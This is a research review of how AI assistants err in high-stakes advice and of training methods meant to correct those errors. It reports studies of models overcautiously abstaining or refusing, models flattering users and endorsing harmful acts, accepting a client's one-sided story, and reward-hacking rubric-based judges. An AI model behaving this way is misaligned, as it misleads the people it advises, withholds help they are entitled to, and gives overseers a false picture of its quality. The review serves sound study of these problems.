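It is harder to agree on whether a woman should leave her job because her manager hates her than on whether a man with chest pain should go to hospital. A study of personal advice therefore has to judge answers against an outside standard, such as what strangers would say, and the size of any lean depends partly on which standard it uses. Law and computer security fall in between, because a court ruling or a product manual settles many questions once the facts are known.

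### Taking the asker's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models approved of what people had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and seven open models. They were given 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. In all of the Reddit posts, the forum's voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

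| Questions | Models approved | People approved |
|---|---|---|
| General advice | about 87% | 39% |
| Quarrels in which voters condemned the asker | 51% | 0% |
| Harmful acts | 47% | no comparison |

The paper's main result is that models approved 49% more often than people. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, averaged over the first two rows, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The 87% figure depends on the same interpretation.

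These rates exclude the many replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For the harmful acts, the median model's rate is based on 1,432 replies. If each model saw all 6,560 statements, a typical one clearly approved of about 10% of them, which is several hundred endorsements of harmful behaviour but far less than half.

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the quarrels, in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was acceptable. The most popular human answer was that the lack of bins meant visitors were expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

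Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy because the reply supports the person, not necessarily their claims. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the reply contradicts the statement but still flatters them. A test that counts only agreement with stated beliefs would miss this. The predicted direction of error also differs, since a self-critical person would get reassurance instead of agreement.

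### Are forum voters a fair standard?

Because voters had condemned the asker in all 2,000 quarrels, a model could err only by approving. The 51% figure therefore doesn't measure whether models also condemn people the voters would have cleared. Models could lean either way on the general questions, but those have no agreed answers. People who advise strangers online may also be too harsh, which would explain part of the gap.

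Meng's letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026) calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of rewards based on users' preferences, but raises questions about the study's methods and interpretation. In their reply, Cheng and colleagues concede that no single human baseline is perfect. People use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and each role calls for a different level of agreement. The researchers chose strangers with no stake in the quarrel because users often take AI for a neutral source. Their findings held when they used crowd-workers' judgements instead of the forum's. They don't know whether friends and relatives, who have a relationship to protect, would have been closer to the models.

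The voters, like the models, also read only the asker's account. If someone's own account of a quarrel persuades strangers that he was in the wrong, the case against him is probably strong. The Reddit result, despite its one-sided design, is therefore more convincing than the general-advice result.

### Why people prefer the flattering answer

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four Reddit quarrels and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat with a model that approved or disapproved of their actions.

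In the imagined quarrels, approval made people 62% and 43% surer that they were in the right, and 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. In the real quarrels, it made them 25% surer and 10% less willing. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval. Neither a warmer tone nor a label saying a human had written the reply significantly changed people's certainty or willingness to make amends.

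The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The third experiment had no independent verdict on who was at fault, so some of the people who became more certain may have been right. All three experiments measured intentions after a single exchange, not whether anyone later apologised.

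Participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher for quality, trusted the approving model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. Training a model on such ratings would favour the replies that left people less willing to make amends. Unlike the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment, someone who skips an apology and loses a friend may never connect the loss to the advice, so they might never correct their rating.

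The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations. Users at first gave positive ratings to the rare exchanges that undermined their ability to make decisions.

Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on their participants' ratings, so this feedback loop is an inference. It also doesn't fit well with *ELEPHANT*'s finding that preferred answers in existing datasets were no more likely to accept the user's framing. Perhaps the participants rewarded approval because the conduct was their own, or they had been asked to imagine that it was.

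Flattery is less common in ordinary use than in these tests. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and used a classifier to find those in which people sought personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). The classifier measured failure to push back or speak frankly, so its rates aren't comparable with Cheng and colleagues'. Many people in the sample may also have needed no correction.

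Anthropic's explanation for the relationship figure partly supports the claim about training. The company, quoted in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*, thinks Claude struggles to stay neutral because it is trained to be helpful and empathetic, while users push back and tell only one side of the story. But pushback and one-sided accounts would make it hard for any adviser to stay neutral, regardless of training.

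### Life-changing decisions

In a small study, Cahyono and Subramanian found that models differ in how they respond to pressure. They tested seven follow-up messages, including "Are you sure?" and demands for agreement. When the user didn't want to go ahead and asked the model to agree, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat moved towards "no" more than 70% of the time. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, mostly kept its answer under all seven messages. It also asked six or more questions in about half of its free-text replies, compared with about a tenth for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-Chat asked even more questions than o4-mini, so a model can ask many questions and still change its answer under pressure.

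A move towards "no" can make advice safer or more dangerous, depending on the question. "No" is the cautious answer for someone asking whether to put an inheritance into a single investment, but it could be the dangerous one for someone asking whether to leave a partner who humiliates and controls them. A count of moves towards "no" therefore combines cautious answers with potentially dangerous ones.

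The study's safety scores have a related problem, because GPT-4o graded the replies under rules that treated firm instructions as unsafe and open-ended questions as safe. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored lowest, at 90%, often losing points for plainly telling people to leave an abusive partner or arguing against a reckless investment. o4-mini scored 100%. A model trained with this score as a reward could learn to ask an abused woman how she feels about her options without ever advising her to leave.

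Cahyono and Subramanian also changed how cautious a small Qwen model sounded without retraining it. They averaged its internal activity on 50 high-stakes prompts and on 50 low-stakes prompts, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while it wrote. Adding the difference brought in words such as "carefully", and subtracting it made the advice more direct. But adding it evidently also made the model somewhat less coherent, since it answered a question about whether to take a walk or stretch with advice about buying a laptop.

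### Invented cases, misread cases and false premises

A model that answers legal questions can invent a case or rule, misread a real one, or accept a false premise in the question. Rewarding correct answers should encourage models to invent cases and rules, and rewarding approval should encourage them to accept false premises. Neither reward gives a particular reason to expect misreading, which looks more like a lack of skill.

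Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial legal research tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each tool searches a legal database, then writes an answer from the documents it finds. The researchers put 202 questions to each tool and marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim being made. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw on one in three.

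Comparing the answers with the documents behind them suggested why they went wrong. An answer could have more than one cause:

| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search found poor sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source didn't apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
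| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The tools sometimes invented law. Westlaw, for example, cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. But in several of its errors, it cited real cases, including US Supreme Court decisions, and got the outcome backwards. A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real one to catch this kind of error.

The tools were most accurate on the 22 questions with a false premise, where training for approval should have caused the most errors. For example, asked for a case showing that government negligence can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI correctly answered that it can't. The result is weaker than it looks, because on these questions the researchers also gave credit for refusals that mentioned finding no relevant sources, and Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer most of them. The questions were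 also ones a professional would ask, with nothing personal at stake. The tools date from spring 2024, and their makers have since changed them.

Models that know a subject better also seem more likely to challenge false premises about it. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) included 51 misleading questions about Islamic law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 92% of the false premises, but most of the other models were more easily misled, which the paper links to their weaker grasp of the subject.

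### When the client tells the story

People who consult a lawyer usually tell a story that is partly wrong, rather than ask a precise research question. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) recreated this situation from 461 Chinese and US court cases. A simulated client knew only what one party had believed. The model being tested could question the client for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo, which other models scored against the court's findings.

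GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models, scoring 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. It scored 0.934 for making claims that the conversation supported, so it seldom invented anything. But a memo can be faithful to the conversation and still be wrong, because the conversation contains the client's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report that models accepted the client's view of the case, asked questions that tended to confirm it, and based their legal arguments on it. A client advised this way might go to court with a case that a sceptical lawyer would have told them to settle.

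That lean fits the claim about approval, but the differences between clients fit the incomplete-question explanation better. Each case ran four times, with a client who was cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial. Models struggled most with clients who deferred to them or said little, and lost most of their marks by failing to draw out the facts. If approval-seeking were the main cause, we might expect models to do worst with the adversarial client, who resists the lawyer's guidance. A fuller test would make the other party the client and check whether the memo then favored that party.

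### Security advice

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) uses 450 questions from Reddit about online privacy, safety and security, such as how to recover a hacked account or whether an abuser could be tracking someone. Experts wrote marking instructions for each question. Eighteen models answered every question five times and scored 82% on average, but 14% of the answers scored below 65%. That share ranged from 7% for GPT-5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3. A low score doesn't always mean harmful advice, because the marks also covered tone and clarity.

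Many of the worst answers ignored the asker's circumstances. When someone asked how to remove spyware, most models gave technical steps without warning that suddenly removing it could provoke a violent partner. The researchers had kept only questions with enough detail to answer in one reply, so missing information doesn't explain these failures well.

The errors include both understating and overstating risk. Some models dismissed possible location tracking by a stalker as mere intimidation, and others failed to mention that copying a file into an encrypted vault leaves the original in place. But one model told a person with a suspected virus to get rid of the device, and another described a login as "incredibly alarming" without considering that the family might share the account. Meiklejohn and colleagues don't count how many errors went in each direction. Models did best on questions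 about scams, where false reassurance can cost people their savings.

### What recurs and what depends on the subject

In personal and legal advice, as in medicine, models ask users too few questions and omit necessary points. In *DLawBench*, GLM-5.1 covered 77% of the relevant facts in its memos but asked only 36% of the follow-up questions that experts thought necessary. The models whose results *HelpBench* breaks down left out 11% to 21% of the points that a good answer needed, and included 7% to 13% of the misconceptions that experts had listed.

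How often models side with the asker depends much more on the subject. They often did so when people asked about their own conduct, but this was rarely a cause of errors in legal research. This may be because a research tool has documents that can contradict the user, while an assistant asked about a quarrel has only the user's account. It may also be because people care more about being told they behaved well than about being right on a bankruptcy deadline. None of these studies separates the two explanations. One way to do so would be to give a model the other person's account of the quarrel as well.

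The direction of error is clearest in Cheng and colleagues' general questions, where models were far more approving than people, although they could have been harsher. In legal research, a misread case could help either side, and Magesh and colleagues didn't record which side each error helped. *DLawBench* describes models favouring the client, but its main scores combine that error with every other kind. *HelpBench* would be the easiest to extend because its marking instructions already list the harmful statements to avoid. A researcher could label each statement as false reassurance or false alarm and count them again across the 40,500 answers.

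## Training methods for advice where mistakes are costly

A developer who finds that an assistant's advice consistently errs in one direction can change what training rewards. Researchers have tried rewarding assistants for stating their confidence accurately and for admitting ignorance, and have proposed penalizing them for agreeing with mistaken users. Others have changed who judges the answers, or had the judge wait for the outcome before rating the advice. Each method can reduce a particular error, but several have also produced new ones.

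### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model that earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one loses nothing by sounding certain. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues make the model state its confidence with each answer and subtract a penalty when that confidence is off:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

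Suppose the assistant tells the woman that her painkiller is safe with her tablets, and this has a 60% chance of being right. If the assistant states 60% confidence, it earns 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, an average of 0.36. If it states 100%, it earns 1 or −1, an average of 0.20. In general, if it states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, it earns p² − (q − p)² on average. It therefore earns the most by stating confidence p, and it should still choose the answer most likely to be right.

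Some other penalties for miscalibration would encourage wrong answers. The logarithmic score, for example, adds log q to the reward after a correct answer and log(1 − q) after a wrong one. The honest 60% answer averages about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. RLCR avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1 point.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, and often removed some of those paragraphs. They measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

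| Training | Correct answers | Confidence gap | Confidence gap on unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 53 | 40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 46 |
| Reward for correctness, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 7 | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 21 |

RLCR almost closed the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, the university's news article about the work, says the method fixes overconfidence. That claim is too strong for unfamiliar questions, where the gap was 21 points, which could mean stating 90% confidence and being right 69% of the time. The classifier, a second model that predicts whether each answer is right, did nearly as well, so a developer could get much of the benefit without changing the reward, but would have to train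 and run two large models.

A model trained with RLCR also takes more compute to run, because it writes an analysis of its own uncertainty. Its answers averaged 249 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 92 for the model rewarded only for correctness. Without the analysis, the average fell to 113 tokens, but the confidence gap rose to 9 points.

The RLCR-trained model's stated confidence was also only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the model assigned higher confidence to the right answer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

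Even perfect calibration wouldn't determine how much risk is acceptable. At the earlier weighting of 50 to 1, the man with chest pain should stay at home only if that is more than 98% likely to be safe. An assistant could tell him, accurately, that it is 95% sure he has indigestion, and earn about 0.90 of a possible 1 point. He or the developer would still have to work out that 95% isn't enough. The reward also penalizes false reassurance and false alarms equally.

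### Rewarding "I don't know"

A reward for abstaining sets a threshold for answering. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave two small models 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a varying amount, r, for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so a model should answer only if p is above (1 + r)/2. They tested this on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams:

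| Reward for "I don't know" | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

With r at 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether, which may have been the best response to the reward. Granite got only about 47% of the questions right before training, so unless it could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it would get a higher reward by never answering. A reward that suits one model can therefore train a weaker one to answer nothing.

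Qwen still answered more than half of the questions at that setting. Before training, when it could already choose "I don't know", it got 65% right and 27% wrong. Training therefore removed about one correct answer for every error it prevented. That would be worthwhile for questions about drug interactions, where an error does more harm than a correct answer does good. But Jha and colleagues tested the models on only about 100 questions, so sampling error alone could shift these percentages by up to 10 points.

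Reinforcement learning also requires the model to abstain sometimes during training, so that abstentions can be rewarded. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, and never did after training with r at −0.25. The researchers then added a preliminary stage in which Granite imitated examples where a random 30% of the answers had been replaced with "I don't know". With that stage and r at −0.5, Granite abstained on 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. Without it, Granite got 66% right and 34% wrong. The extra abstentions reduced errors by 8 percentage points, but they also reduced correct answers by 31 points.

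The training method in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) lost far fewer correct answers. The researchers collected web pages relevant to each training question in advance. During training, a larger model checked each answer against the most relevant passages. An answer earned 1 if the larger model found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. "I don't know" also earned 1 because it contradicts nothing. The researchers call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward.

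They tested Qwen3-8B on PopQA, which asks about often obscure facts, and GPQA, which asks difficult science questions:

| Test | Correct, before | Correct, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after | Abstained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20% | 18% | 71% | 27% | 55.2% |
| GPQA | 49% | 44% | 50% | 28% | 27.5% |

For each correct answer it lost by abstaining, the model avoided roughly 18 errors on PopQA and about five on GPQA. If it had abstained at random, it would have lost more than half of its correct answers on PopQA. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so it had kept its knowledge.

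But under this reward, abstaining earns as much as a correct answer and carries no risk, so a model that maximised the reward alone could abstain on everything. The penalty for drifting too far from the starting model prevents this. When the researchers made that penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers that left little for the checker to contradict.

The reward also doesn't penalize omissions. In biographies, the model made far fewer false claims and kept nearly all the true ones, which is what a reader would want. But a reply to the man with chest pain could leave out his arm without contradicting any web page. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical advice were omissions, and this reward does not train a model to correct them. It also takes a lot of compute, because a checker with 32 billion parameters has to process every answer the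 model writes in training.

### Telling useful caution from blanket abstention

If someone injured in an accident asks how long he has to file a claim, an assistant that always tells him to ask a lawyer will never give a wrong deadline. It would get a perfect score on a test that counts only wrong answers, even though he may not be able to afford a lawyer and the deadline may be close.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, use a two-stage test to detect this. Whenever a model abstains, they make it guess and check whether the guess is right. They can then calculate

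abstention score = share of would-be errors withheld + share of would-be correct answers given − 1

A model that abstains without regard to whether it is right scores 0, and one that withholds exactly its errors scores 1.

When the researchers told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it withheld 88% of the PopQA answers it would have gotten wrong, but also 53% of those it would have gotten right, for a score of 0.35. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions under the same instruction. Neither model had any extra training, so blanket abstention can come from instructions alone.

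Zong and colleagues then asked GPT-5 mini to rate its confidence, gave it principles about truthfulness, and told it that it would score 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. The model now abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and only 19% of those it would have got right, which raised its score to 0.44. Withholding the answers in which it had stated the least confidence produced a slightly higher score of 0.48.

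Instructing a model costs much less than retraining it, but doesn't guarantee that the model will apply the intended confidence threshold. Under these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70%, yet 36% of the answers GPT-5 mini gave were wrong.

### Penalising agreement

To reduce sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement.

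In the analysis behind their covariance theorem, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) before rescaling. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers and m₀ its average over corrections. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ), so the odds stay where they started if

m₁ × e^(−βλ) = m₀

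and therefore

λ = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

In the earlier example, agreeing answers earned 1.0 and corrections earned 0.5. The ratio m₁/m₀ is then e^(0.5β), so λ is 0.5 at any strength of optimisation. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training would still agree 30% of the time afterwards, instead of rising to 76% at β = 4.

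When rewards are less uniform, the penalty depends on β. Suppose again that every agreeing answer earns 1, while corrections earn 0 nine times out of ten and 3 otherwise. The penalty should then be about 0.40 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 2, where the rare excellent corrections already reduce agreement.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty keeps the model closer to what training would otherwise have produced than any other way of preventing a rise in agreement. But it doesn't reduce the agreement already present when training starts. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open model families was there before preference training, so a penalty at that stage would have prevented little of it. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their exact penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection.

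The penalty also requires a detector that reliably identifies, during training, when a user holds a false belief and the answer endorses it. If the detector can't distinguish false beliefs from true ones, training will discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right. A reply can also endorse the man's theory implicitly, by going straight to advice about antacids without saying "yes, it's indigestion".

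In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, suppose a model agrees 30% of the time before training and the detector misses a fifth of those agreeing answers. After training at β = 4, the model would agree 49% of the time, and the detector would miss about two-thirds of those agreeing answers. Training would have reduced open agreement and increased the subtle kind, so a developer who measured sycophancy with the same detector would see an improvement.

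Corrections to a reward can also go too far. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, too often scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Likewise, penalising agreement too heavily could produce an assistant that contradicts people needlessly.

### Independent raters and experts' criteria

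A developer can change who judges the answers instead of adjusting the reward. If Shapira and colleagues' untested conjecture about shared beliefs is right, raters who judge replies to other people's prompts should reward agreement less. But these raters could still share a common misconception with the person who wrote the prompt, or fail to spot the error, as Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers sometimes did.

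Experts are better at spotting errors in high-stakes advice, and developers can turn their judgement into written criteria. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Its developers worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used criteria of this kind as a reward. In one version, a judge model checks each criterion and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets, with a weight of 1.0 for essential points and 0.3 for optional ones. In another, the judge reads all the criteria and gives a single mark out of ten. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the single mark on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

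| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Specific criteria helped, but the physicians' criteria did no better than criteria a model wrote from reference answers. Experts may therefore be able to contribute by writing or approving answers, without writing detailed criteria for each one. All the scores are low, partly because the model is small.

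These gains may also be partly illusory, because GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and in the paper's main tests. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. They trained a similar Qwen model on medical questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Every 25 steps, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge.

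Many of the mistaken marks went to answers that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion required telling the man to call an ambulance and not to drive himself, the judge might give credit to an answer that only told him to call an ambulance. In other cases, the judge credited something the answer had only implied, or accepted a broadly related statement instead of the required one.

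A stronger judge costs much more to run, and it can't make up for what the criteria leave out. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the frontier models rated the trained model above the original when they marked by the criteria, but below it when they judged overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the criteria caused this, because most of the gains were on criteria that check whether something is present. None of their criteria had a negative weight, which their formula reserves for undesirable content. An answer could therefore score higher by including more, and a false statement lost no points unless it broke one of the listed criteria. Their evidence is a correlation, and they didn't retrain the model with better criteria. If they are right, expert criteria could reduce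 omissions, which the retrieval-based reward doesn't address, but could also encourage the unsupported claims that the retrieval-based reward removes.

### Judging advice after the outcome

A rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice influences that prediction. An assistant can therefore raise its rating by making the likely outcome sound better. Liang and colleagues remove this incentive by having a language model simulate what happens next and show the rater the result. The simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, so exaggeration no longer raises the rating. They argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate.

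The method greatly reduced shoppers' regret in the experiment and improved simulated advice about restaurants and courses. After the model was trained only on shopping, its average accuracy on a general hallucination test rose from 44% to 50%, but its score on a sycophancy test barely improved, from 68.5% to 66.7% (lower is better). Removing the reward for false optimism may therefore do little to reduce other kinds of agreement.

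Training this way requires a believable simulation of what people will do and what will happen as a result. That is easy when someone asks whether a television has 8K resolution, but much harder when they ask whether to leave a job. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may be inadequate when consequences unfold over many stages.

Feedback given in hindsight can also miss excessive caution. In the study with real shoppers, people who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products. If the assistant had talked someone out of buying a suitable television, that person would not have found out, and their rating would not have reflected the mistake. Likewise, someone whom an assistant talks out of taking a good job may never find out what it would have been like.

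Rare disasters are a greater problem. Suppose the man has a 5% chance of a heart attack, and a rater compares "stay at home" with "go to hospital" after seeing one simulated outcome. In 95% of the simulations he has nothing serious, and the rater prefers the advice that saved him a trip. A reward model fitted to those choices would score "stay at home" about 2.9 points higher, yet at the 50-to-1 weighting, staying at home does more than twice as much harm on average as going to hospital. The error arises because the comparisons record which advice turned out better but not by how much. A developer could avoid it by showing the rater many outcomes at once, or by using the amount of harm as the reward.

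### What to measure before release

Each of these methods can shift errors to places its own judge doesn't check, so a developer needs a release test that doesn't rely on that judge. For high-stakes advice, the test should record whether each error left the person too cautious or not cautious enough, and weight the error by the harm it could do. It should also repeat each case with different hints about what the person wants to hear.

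Here is how the results might look for 1,000 people with chest pain, 100 of whom are having emergencies. The figures are invented:

| What the asker adds | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Total errors | Total harm if a miss counts 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 150 | 160 | 650 |
| "It's probably indigestion" | 25 | 90 | 115 | 1,340 |
| "I'm scared it's my heart" | 4 | 300 | 304 | 500 |

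This assistant makes the fewest total errors when the asker suggests indigestion, but that is also when it does the most harm. The first row shows which way its advice leans when the asker gives no hint, and the differences between rows show how far it follows the asker, neither of which a single average would show.

The weight of 50 is a value judgement, and doctors and patients may disagree about it. A developer can partly avoid the dispute by reporting the weight at which the choice between two versions changes. If one version misses six more emergencies than another but raises 90 fewer false alarms, it does less harm only if a miss is less than 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

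Abstentions and referrals need their own penalty in training, because someone told to "ask a pharmacist" at midnight may have trouble reaching one. Zong and colleagues' method of forcing a model to guess would show how many of those referrals replaced errors and how many withheld good answers. When a question has no agreed answer, such as whether to leave a job, a developer can still check whether the advice changes when the user states a different wish but the same facts.

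The test also needs many different emergencies. If an assistant handles 100 separate emergencies without a miss, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, and it would take about 300 to lower that limit to 1%. Asking about one emergency 300 times would measure only how consistently the assistant handles that case. Ramaswamy and colleagues' figure for missed emergencies came from only two scenarios, as did Kopka and colleagues'. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but performance still dropped by a third in the worst case. A developer should therefore also ask each question several times and report the most harmful answer, because the person who receives it may act on it without asking again.
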